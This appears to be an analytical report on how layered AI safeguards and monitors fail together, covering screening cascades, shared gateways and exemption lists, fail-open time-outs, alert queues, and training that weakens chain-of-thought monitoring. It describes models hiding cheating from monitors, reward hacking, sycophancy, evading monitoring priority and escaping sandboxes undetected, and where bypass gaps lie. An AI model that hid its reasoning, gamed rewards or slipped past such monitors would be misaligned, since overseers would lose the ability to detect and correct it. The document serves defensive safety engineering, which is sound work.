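The top three techniques are the cheapest to add to current models, and they differ only on collusion. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to a shared training process, in which developers train a model on a huge body of text and then adjust its behaviour with feedback.

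Dung and Mai based their comparison on theoretical arguments, without measuring how often any technique fails, and their discussion contradicts their table in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the discussion that it may be prone to both. They considered only ways of making the model itself safe, so their results offer little evidence about classifiers, monitors or human review. The comparison is most useful as a warning that the techniques used in refusal training may be less independent than their number suggests.

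### When one better model in every layer is still an improvement

A company could reasonably accept more similar layers if using the same model made all of them better. The joint miss rate of two layers is one layer's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the other layer also misses. Putting a better model in both layers lowers each layer's miss rate but may raise that share.

Suppose the two old layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, independently of each other, so 1% get past both. The table shows how low the new model's miss rate must be for the new pair to match that 1%.

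| Share of one new layer's misses that the other also misses | Miss rate at which the new pair matches the old |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

If the new layers' misses overlap completely, the new model's own miss rate has to be as low as the old pair's joint miss rate. To match three independent old layers, it would need a miss rate of 0.1%. This is easier if the old layers were already correlated. In the earlier example of disguised requests, two layers that each missed 5% jointly missed 1.69%, so a new model that missed 1.5% would miss less than they did, even with complete overlap.

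The quality of safeguards can matter far more than their variety. In tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard model alone let through 3% of attacks, while the other six safeguards together let through 57%. Alotaibi and Ahmed had estimated a lower figure for the six, 47%, from testing them separately. But the guard model let through 19% of a different kind of attack, and a company that relied on it alone would have had no other safeguard to stop those attacks.

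Jha also found that the best single monitor did at least as well as a group. On attacks he had not used to choose the monitors, the best single monitor scored 0.733, compared with 0.723 for the best group of three. His groups averaged their members' scores, so a weak monitor could lower the group's score even when a strong one detected an attack. Letting any layer block a request on its own avoids this problem, but each extra layer then adds false alarms. Combining different models works better when they are about equally good. Chen found that combining three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

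Companies also don't have to upgrade every layer to the same model. Once one layer has the better model, the best choice for the other is whichever model catches more of the harmful requests that the first layer lets through. Suppose the new model misses 2% of harmful requests, and the old one, from a different lineage, independently misses 10%. Together they miss 0.2%. Two copies of the new model would do better only if each missed less than 10% of what the other let through. In the constructed example, the old monitor missed 7% of the requests that the new classifier let through, while its replacement missed 34% of them, despite having a lower miss rate overall.

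Attackers make this choice harder because, as Ghanem points out, an attack developed against one model often works on others with a similar structure. Two layers from one lineage may share few failures on ordinary harmful requests but many more on requests designed to fool that lineage. The old model, however, may miss more and more as the models it monitors become more capable.

Another option is to give the layers different inputs without lowering their quality. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic compared a probe of the guarded model's activations with two text classifiers. All three were trained on similar data. On about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores,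 and used less compute. Anthropic chose the averaging weights for each pair on the same exchanges it used for the comparison, which inflates the results somewhat, though equal weights did almost as well for the pair with the probe. The probe may still share weaknesses with the guarded model's refusal training.

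## Safeguards that share a serving path, a switch or a review queue

Two safeguards can be built from different models, data and policies and still fail together because of how a company connects them. The connections determine which requests each safeguard receives, what can turn it off and who responds to its alerts. Engineers can change these connections without changing the safeguards, so each team's tests of its own safeguard give the same results as before.

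### A cheap screen in front of a stronger monitor

Cost is an obvious reason to rearrange safeguards. A language model that reasons about each request can be slow and expensive to run, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* acknowledges this about one such model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool-using work for customers has a "significant compute cost".

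A company can spend less on monitoring by using two-stage screening like that protecting Fable 5.1, in which the stronger monitor runs only on what a less expensive first stage flags. Engineers call this a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a layer requiring little computation quickly rejected most of the negative examples.

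If two layers both read everything and either can block, a harmful request has to get past both. In a cascade where the monitor has the final say, getting past either one is enough:

parallel pair's miss rate = share of cases that both would miss

cascade's miss rate = screen's miss rate + monitor's miss rate − share of cases that both would miss

In this invented example, a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A fast screen runs in parallel. Because the screen blocks requests on its own, the company has tuned it to flag only 0.1% of harmless requests, but it misses 40% of harmful ones. To save money, the company then retunes the screen to flag far more requests and sends only those to the monitor. The table shows the case where the screen and the monitor make errors independently.

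| Arrangement | Harmless traffic the monitor reads | Harmful requests missed, per 1,000 | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read everything and either can block | 100% | 20 | 1.1% |
| Cascade with a screen that misses 10% | 10% | 145 | 0.1% |
| Cascade with a looser screen that misses 1% | 30% | 60 | 0.3% |

The cheaper cascade lets through seven times as many harmful requests as the parallel pair, although the monitor still misses only 5% when its team tests it directly. The monitoring bill falls by about 90% and users see far fewer wrongful blocks, so the figures that people check every day improve. The company could use some of that improvement to make the monitor stricter, but no setting can make it catch the 100 requests that never reach it.

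Independent misses slightly increase the number of requests a cascade misses, although they reduce the number a parallel pair misses. If the monitor missed only requests that the screen also misses, the cascade would miss 100 requests instead of 145.

The loss is larger when several monitors share a screen. If two independent monitors each miss 5% of harmful requests and both read everything, together they would miss 2.5 per 1,000. If they read only what a screen flags, and the screen misses 10% of harmful requests, about 102 per 1,000 get through. Adding a third monitor would catch only two more.

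### What published cascades cost and catch

*CT0* (2026) tested a cascade on jailbreak attempts and similar-looking harmless requests. A screen scored each request in about 8 milliseconds. Only requests with middling scores, about 34% of the total, went to a slower language model, the judge. The cascade caught 94.4% of the harmful requests. On a smaller sample, the judge alone caught 96.7% of the harmful requests, with the same false-alarm rate.

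Based on the published thresholds, about 4.5% of harmful requests scored too low for the screen to flag them or pass them to the judge. The cascade missed 5.6% in total, so the screen caused about four-fifths of the misses, and a perfect judge would have prevented only the other fifth. *CT0* concludes that the cascade's value on this task is its lower cost.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared a single classifier that read everything with a cascade whose first stage passed about 10% of traffic to a second classifier. Testers looked for attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. They found two such attacks on the single classifier in 226,000 queries and five on the cascade in 569,000, which is almost the same rate. The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute, although much of the saving came from a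 more efficient second-stage classifier.

These counts are too small to rule out that the cascade is twice as vulnerable. The cascade's second stage also came from a newer Claude model, and any improvement in it could have made up for requests the screen failed to flag. Anthropic set the screen's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from earlier testing, but that is weaker evidence of how well the screen would flag new kinds of attack.

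The production version replaced the screen with a probe and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. It used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier, and testers found one serious attack in roughly 198,000 attempts. The probe determines which exchanges reach the classifier, and it also has 55% of the weight in the final score for those exchanges, compared with 45% for the classifier.

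This weighting helps because the component that uses less compute isn't always the weaker one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites research in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher. If the monitor's output alone decided the outcome, a request the probe had caught could still get through, whereas an average preserves some of the probe's warning. But probes may need regular upkeep. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), they needed examples from deployment to outperform language models that had only been given instructions.

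Blocking systems built this way can still add a lot to refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak that let an attacker complete 83% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking switched off. With blocking on, the figure was 10%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI patched the weakness. But in every round of testing, the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and exact policy.

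### Checks on one gateway and one log

Companies often send traffic through a gateway, a service that receives every request and passes it to the safeguards. They usually do this so that engineers can maintain one connection instead of several. If the gateway shortens long conversations to reduce delay, or fails to unpack a new type of attachment, every safeguard behind it checks the same incomplete text. None of them reports an error, because each correctly processed the text it received.

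Microsoft's Azure runs prompts and answers through the same filtering system. OpenAI's two-tier monitor also checks both, and the GPT-5.6 card gives enough figures to estimate how much the prompt and answer checks overlap. The estimate assumes that OpenAI measured both checks on the same cases and counted a case as caught overall if either check caught it.

| Domain | Prompt check misses | Answer check misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent |
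|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

In both domains, the checks miss the same case about four times as often as independent checks would. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the answer check lowers the miss rate by less than one percentage point. A shared path could produce this overlap, but so could the test cases, which OpenAI deliberately chose to be difficult and borderline. Separate results for each tier would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports results only for the combined system.

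Slower safeguards, such as account monitoring and human review, usually depend on logs. A company may keep only a sample of its logs to save storage, or leave out the output of an agent's tools because it is bulky. Every safeguard that uses those logs then lacks the same evidence.

Businesses that serve many people through a single OpenAI account can attach an identifier for each person, which lets OpenAI direct enforcement at the right person. Without the identifier, account-level safeguards have a harder time telling one persistent attacker from hundreds of ordinary customers.

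New products can also create new serving paths. When OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on agents, it compared their safeguards with those in Codex, its programming agent. The safeguards blocked 92% of exploit-development and attack-simulation requests in both products. For other high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in Dots and 85% in the baseline setup. Comparing block rates is a good way to detect a safeguard that somebody forgot to connect, though the totals could also match because one layer compensated for another.

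### Switches and exemption lists

False alarms create pressure for exemptions. OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that they could create friction for harmless users. A security company that is repeatedly blocked by three safeguards doesn't want to apply to three teams for exemptions. A single exemption list that all three safeguards use is simpler for everyone, but a mistaken entry then relaxes all of them.

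The three independent layers in the earlier beta-factor example each missed 5% of harmful requests, and all three missed the same request 125 times per million. Now suppose that one harmful request in 1,000 comes from an account that is wrongly on a list that switches off all three layers. All three would then miss about 1,125 per million, nine times as many. Each layer's own miss rate would rise only from 5% to about 5.1%, which its team would probably take for noise. The share of harmful requests from exempt accounts could be much higher than one in 1,000 if attackers look for such accounts to steal.

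OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers gives an idea of how much more someone can do with a trusted account. Under its Daybreak Blue setting, Astra completes 92% of tasks that involve creating proof-of-concept exploits, up from 2.4%. OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests, and it requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. Its threat model includes stolen trusted accounts.

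AI providers commonly offer customers exemptions from safeguards. According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, Azure customers can apply for looser filters or for filters that label content without blocking it.

Engineers also build switches to turn off a faulty safeguard quickly. A switch becomes more dangerous if it also turns off the logging that would reveal its use. Anthropic's internal flag, for example, disabled both the classifiers and the logging.

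### Safeguards that fail open together

A classifier that checks an answer before the user receives it adds delay. To limit this delay, engineers may let the answer through if the classifier hasn't finished within a set time. This is called failing open, and Google chose it for its quota checks after the 2025 outage. The risk may be acceptable for one safeguard that rarely times out, particularly if another safeguard is still checking.

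When one safeguard times out, another may time out too, because classifiers often share processors to save money and a surge in traffic can slow all of them at once. If two classifiers each time out on 1% of requests for unrelated reasons, one request in 10,000 gets neither check. That rises to one in 100 if the same surges cause all the time-outs, although each team still sees a 1% time-out rate for its own classifier.

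These time-outs are also easy to leave out of a miss rate. A team that tests its classifier on a lightly loaded machine will record none, and software that counts only "allowed" and "blocked" may record an unfinished check as allowed. Microsoft advises developers who use its content filter to check the filter's result for errors as well as blocks.

Blocking everything when a classifier is unavailable avoids unchecked answers, but customers lose service whenever the classifier fails. A monitor that runs alongside an agent can review what it missed after it recovers, though that may be too late to stop a harmful action.

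### One queue for every alert

Human reviewers are expensive, and few can judge a biology or hacking request, so a company with three monitors may send all their alerts to one team. Suppose the team can read 500 alerts a day and receives 150 from each monitor. If one monitor's owners lower its threshold to catch more, and it starts sending 400, the team receives 700 alerts a day and can't read 200 of them. If the team picks alerts at random, about 86 of the unread ones come from the other two monitors. The measured detection rates of those two monitors don't change, because their owners count the alerts raised, not the alerts read.

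Companies can use software to sort the alerts first, but this puts another cascade in front of the reviewers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of internal monitoring before the human response: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each of four stages missed 5% of the harmful cases it received and passed on only the rest, about 19% of harmful cases would never reach a person.

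An alert can also reach the queue with too low a priority. OpenAI's production monitoring pages the security team only for the highest-priority issues. In tests where OpenAI tried to get its models to evade monitoring, Astra running as a Dot sometimes avoided that priority. A monitor built for the test, with access to everything the agent did, caught nearly all behaviour of the same kind. OpenAI expects its production system to get better at assigning priorities.

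### How little deployers publish about these paths

OpenAI calls the safeguards section of its Astra card a public summary of an internal report, and says the summary leaves out details that could help attackers. That risk is a good reason to keep thresholds, time limits and exemption rules secret, but a weaker reason to withhold how many harmful test cases a screen fails to pass on. The safeguards sections of the Astra and GPT-5.6 cards omit that number, as well as which safeguards share a log or a switch and the fraction of alerts that people read.

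Anthropic's paper on its classifiers gives more detail about costs, weights and the share of traffic that reaches each stage, but it too lacks an exact figure for how many attacks its screen fails to pass on.

Outside checks are rare and mostly confidential. For example, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test that found gaps in what OpenAI's internal monitoring covered in July, but the full findings are in a 61-page report for OpenAI's staff.

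## Checks that lose independence through training

An engineer can find a shared gateway or switch by tracing a request through the running system, but training can tie a model to the check on it without leaving any such connection. A monitor that looks for cheating is informative because nobody has rewarded the model for looking honest to it. If a developer starts rewarding the model whenever the monitor finds nothing, the model can earn the reward either by not cheating or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't recognise.

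In an invented example, an agent cheats on 100 of 10,000 programming tasks, and a monitor flags 90 of those 100. The developer then trains the agent with a penalty for every flag. If flags become rarer, the developer can't tell from the count alone whether the agent is cheating less or has learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

| What the agent learns | Tasks with cheating | Flagged | Not flagged |
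|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| To cheat less in general | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| To avoid the kinds of cheating the monitor catches | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| To hide the signs of cheating | 100 | 9 | 91 |

The monitor raises nine flags whether the agent has nearly stopped cheating or has learned to hide it. An agent that gives up only the kinds of cheating the monitor catches does cheat less, but the monitor misses all the cheating that remains. Other checks can weaken at the same time. A second monitor that looks for the same signs will miss that cheating too, even if nobody ever used its output in training.

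The blogger thezvi writes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehavior. This rule matters most for the chain of thought. OpenAI found that reasoning models often state a plan to cheat there ("Let's hack"), and that another model can flag it. But when developers apply strong supervision to the reasoning, models can learn to hide the plan and still carry it out. According to OpenAI, reasoning is worth monitoring because ordinary training does not penalize what the model writes there.

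Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that gives an idea of how quickly a check can weaken. Anthropic took transcripts that its training monitor reliably flagged for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. It then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt per transcript, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still caught every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below that threshold.

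Anthropic calls the repeated version of the experiment unrealistically adversarial because the company doesn't train against this monitor. That description is fair as long as the company doesn't start doing so. Reinforcement learning also involves many repeated attempts, and it makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so including the monitor's verdict in the score would make the experiment much more realistic.

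A check can lose independence even when its verdict is kept out of the reward. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model for admitting in its final answer that it had cheated, and the admission disappeared from its reasoning too. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which this effect spread to tasks outside the training set, and in which models learned concealment from documents describing how monitoring works. Rewarding short reasoning can also remove details that a monitor needs. Anthropic says that repeatedly adjusting and retesting a model can have much the same effect as training on the test.

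### Thumbs-up data in the reward and the launch test

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that such updates often combine many small adjustments, which the company tests separately before evaluating the combined model. This one included changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, as the Claude Code changes had, but OpenAI's early view was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

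One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Nobody has to remove the primary signal for this to happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Two teams each make a change that moves ten percentage points of weight from the primary signal to approval:

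| Weight on the primary signal | Honest answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, before either change | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 70%, after either change alone | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 60%, after both | 0.68 | 0.72 |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. In this example, each team could test its own change and correctly find that training still favours honesty.

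OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

The reward and the A/B test therefore seem to have shared a source, although this is an inference from OpenAI's account and the company doesn't say so itself. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, and the test then counted thumbs-ups, so a good result was weak evidence that the answers had improved. OpenAI concluded that the A/B test lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy. The test would have had this problem even without the new reward, because people who enjoy flattery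 would have approved of a flattering model whatever had made it that way. Training on approval made the problem worse by steering the model towards the answers that the test was bad at judging. OpenAI doesn't report how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the result.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well, but later called this the wrong decision.

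The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The testers' vague impression had been better evidence than the A/B results, which were more precise but shared a bias with the reward. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

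### Reasoning that the reward code could see

Flattery is easy to notice, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. When training affects what a model writes in its reasoning, users are much less likely to notice. Mikulik and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

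Anthropic's policy was to keep monitoring and audits out of both training and the development of fixes. When monitoring revealed a problem, the company built a small, separate test that recreated it and used that test to develop a fix. The training data came from a third source. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025).

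The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview disclosed two exceptions. Filters with access to the chain of thought had screened some of the transcripts used in an earlier stage of training. More seriously, a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The affected episodes came from operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic had trained two other models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, with the same fault in place.

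Anthropic later found more leaks. Its August 2026 *Risk Report*, quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimates that reasoning was exposed in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and less than 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The figure for Mythos Preview may be lower than April's because it counts only episodes that Anthropic went on to train on. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously believed almost all the leaks were gone, then found others.

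In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, written before the August report, the AI safety research group Redwood Research criticises Anthropic for letting this happen again. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of its training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether avoiding this was a priority.

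In what it calls wild speculation, Redwood suggests that many groups at Anthropic may have been building training environments in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody may have been directly responsible for checking all of the environments. If so, the error arose from a series of local changes that no one examined together. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation. But the August report, as quoted by thezvi, attributes a different lapse partly to poor communication between teams. In that case, misconfigured filters let unwanted transcripts into the training data for several generations of models.

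Redwood estimates that a few hours of work should have exposed the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a reader who knows to look for exposed reasoning will almost certainly find at least one case in a random sample of 100 reward inputs. If only one episode in 10,000 is faulty, the chance falls to about 1%. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic's new controls aim to bring leakage below 0.1%. At that level, a sample of 100 would reveal leakage less than a tenth of the time. Redwood also suggests an automated test that alters the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes.

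### How much depended on reading the reasoning

Redwood itself offers a good reply to part of this criticism. Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview posed little risk did not rely much on the model's reasoning being easy to monitor, so Redwood doesn't treat the errors as typical of how carefully Anthropic carries out its safety work. Redwood expects the company to take more care over the parts of its plan that matter most.

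Anthropic's April report supports this. The company has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning text fully and accurately describes how the model reasons. Its argument relies only on the weaker claim that a model that never writes about a topic probably isn't doing complicated step-by-step reasoning about it. Anthropic also had evidence that its monitors could work with less reasoning text. In tests where Mythos Preview attempted a hidden side task, the current version of one monitor caught 97% of attempts when the model used extended thinking and 94% when it didn't.

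The exposure still mattered because several checks used the reasoning. Anthropic had two offline monitors on its staff's use of Mythos Preview, both of which could read the agent's chain of thought. Given only the reasoning from side-task attempts selected for their stealth, the monitor that covered responses with extended thinking still flagged 96% of them. The alignment assessment before release also depended on the reasoning, since Anthropic expected a model with hidden goals to reveal them if it couldn't keep secrets. A model that had learned to leave incriminating plans out of its reasoning would weaken the assessment and both monitors together.

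### Measuring whether monitors can still use the reasoning

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict some property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It depends on both the agent and the monitor. An agent that reasons honestly in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't understand French. Their score is:

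monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of good cases that it clears. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that flags 80% of bad cases and clears 95% of good ones scores 0.76. Guessing at random scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores zero. How often a model misbehaves doesn't by itself change the score, so researchers can compare different models, or the same model at different stages of training.

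The hard part is knowing the right answer for each case. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's instructions, such as telling it that showing advanced hacking knowledge will prevent its release. If its behaviour changes, the monitor should be able to tell why.
- In a process test, the agent solves a problem that has only a few possible routes to the answer, and the monitor looks for one of them in the reasoning.
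- In an outcome test, the result itself proves what happened. An agent that passes the tests for an impossible programming task must have tampered with them.

These tests flagged models that Guan and colleagues had deliberately trained with pressure on their reasoning. In the same tests, a monitor given only the reasoning did much better than one given only the actions and final answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models of the time.

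Later work at OpenAI is less reassuring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what their reasoning contains. Measuring these abilities is an imperfect way to assess monitorability, because a model that can hide something may never do so, but the researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

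### What the exposure did to Claude's reasoning

In April Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, measures how often a model completes a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When writing long chains of thought, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. The exposed reasoning may have caused this small but real increase, but Mythos Preview's much greater capability could explain it equally well. On a similar test, Mythos Preview's results were slightly better or slightly worse than Opus 4.6's, depending on the setting.

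By August Anthropic was apparently more pessimistic. According to thezvi's summary of the second report, the company believed the leaks had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. The summary cites SHADE-Arena as the evidence. Separating the effect of the leaks from that of greater capability would require comparing Mythos Preview with a copy trained without the error.

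Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that Claude models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's models, largely because of training, but he doesn't think the accidental exposures are the main cause. Claude models sometimes think in their visible answers, which training does score, and habits learned there can spread to the reasoning. New models also start from the reasoning transcripts of older ones. Anthropic traces that chain back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A fault in one generation's training can therefore affect later generations even after engineers fix the code.

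A stable monitorability score would not rule out damage either. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which concerns a similar accident at OpenAI, describes a hypothetical model that mentions a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected episodes. If a grader lowered the reward only in those episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, and the score would stay the same. Redwood put the chance that the accident had taught OpenAI's models to suppress something of this kind at about 3%. It still counted a stable score as useful evidence that a large effect was unlikely.

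In Redwood's scenario, the model would probably still write down a harmful plan when it tried to carry one out. A monitor for such plans would work about as well as before, but people checking whether the model had bad goals would lose their warning. Training on the model's reasoning can therefore damage one layer much more than another that uses the same text.

Monitoring is also getting harder for reasons unrelated to these accidents. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to the study's figures, as reported in the Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning that would take a strong competition student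 about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

The institute also ran a test in which the monitor saw only actions. In the least protected simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off. This monitor never read the model's reasoning, so training that made the reasoning less revealing can't have caused it to miss the escapes. Growing capability is a more likely cause, and it can weaken monitors of both actions and reasoning at the same time.

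Some of the damage from training may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar tested an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using any monitor's verdict. It improved monitorability in all three kinds of model they tried, whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The researchers knew what had caused the damage, but a company repairing accidental damage may not know which statements its model has stopped making. The reward also might not bring back remarks about goals that the output never reflected.

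## Finding shared dependencies in configurations, data flows and change records

The error that let reward code read Claude's reasoning went unnoticed while Anthropic trained several models. The fault lay in how data moved through the training system, so engineers could find it without waiting for a model to misbehave. They can find many shared dependencies the same way, by listing what each safeguard needs and looking for components that more than one safeguard needs.

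### From a list of parts to minimal cut sets

Reliability engineers turn such a list into a dependency graph, also called a fault graph. Individual parts are at the bottom, and two kinds of gate connect them. An OR gate joins the parts a layer needs, so the layer fails if any one of them fails. An AND gate joins things that back each other up, so they cause a failure only if all of them fail. The top gate is an AND gate that joins the safeguard layers.

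A cut set is a group of parts whose simultaneous failure disables every layer. It is minimal if repairing any one of those parts would restore at least one layer.

Suppose the earlier company with the shared translation service also uses refusal training as a third layer. At first, refusal training and the classifier each depend only on themselves, while the account monitor needs its own model, the translation service and a log store. Then the classifier team starts sending prompts through the translation service. Later, because of the savings, the product team gives the main model translated prompts too. The last column of the table assumes that each of the five parts independently has a 1% chance of failing on a given harmful request.

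| Stage | Minimal cut sets | Smallest set | All layers fail, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either change | Refusal training + classifier + one of: monitor model, translation, logs | 3 parts | 3 |
| Classifier reads translations | Refusal training + translation; refusal training + classifier + monitor model or logs | 2 parts | 102 |
| Main model reads them too | Translation; refusal training + classifier + monitor model or logs | 1 part | 10,002 |

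The classifier team's change raises its own layer's failure rate from 1% to about 2%, but it raises joint failures 34-fold. An alarm for when a set shrinks to one part would not sound until the product team's change. That alarm is still worth having, because a set of one means the layers no longer back each other up against that fault. A second alarm for when the smallest set shrinks at all would have warned the company one change earlier.

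### Independence-as-a-Service

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014) automated this kind of analysis for cloud computing in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*. Their system, INDaaS, looks for shared parts before they cause an outage. Zhai's doctoral thesis (2015), *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*, gives the fullest account of it.

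The customer tells INDaaS which servers and programs to examine and how much redundancy they should have. INDaaS then collects three kinds of dependency: the network routes a server uses, its hardware components and the software packages its programs need. It uses existing tools, including one that infers network dependencies from traffic. It builds the graph from these records, starting at the top. An AND gate joins the redundant servers, an OR gate joins each server's network, hardware and software, and another AND gate joins alternative network routes.

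INDaaS has two ways to find the cut sets, which Zhai calls risk groups. The exact method starts with the individual parts and works upwards. At an OR gate, it pools the sets from the branches below. At an AND gate, it forms every combination that takes one set from each branch. At the end, it discards any set that contains a smaller one. The number of combinations grows quickly. An AND gate over three branches with 100 sets each produces a million.

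The faster method is random sampling. INDaaS flips a coin for each part to decide whether it has failed, works out whether the whole service would fail, and if so records the failed parts. It repeats this many times. Sampling can miss some cut sets and include unnecessary parts in others. On a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices, a million rounds of sampling found 92% of the minimal cut sets in 90 minutes, while the exact method took more than 17 hours.

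INDaaS then ranks the sets by size or, if it has failure probabilities, by their contribution to outages. In one of Zhai's examples, a shared part with a 20% chance of failure is involved in 89% of outages. Two other parts, with failure chances of 10% and 30%, cause an outage only if both fail, and both fail in 13% of outages.

Zhai tried INDaaS on a real data centre's network plan, which offered 190 ways to place two copies of a service. Only 27 avoided an unexpected shared part, so an operator choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking one of these. In a small cloud that Zhai built in a laboratory, the management software had put both copies of a storage service on one server. The software had chosen at random from the least busy machines, which is a sensible way to balance load but ignores redundancy.

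### Comparing providers without revealing their parts

A customer who rents from two cloud providers can't run this analysis, because neither provider will publish its list of parts. INDaaS has a private version for this case:

1. Each provider lists its parts under standard names and turns each name into a coded value.
2. It encrypts and shuffles the values, then passes the list to the next provider.
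3. That provider encrypts and shuffles the list again and passes it on, until every provider has encrypted every list.
4. The providers compare the finished lists and count the matches.

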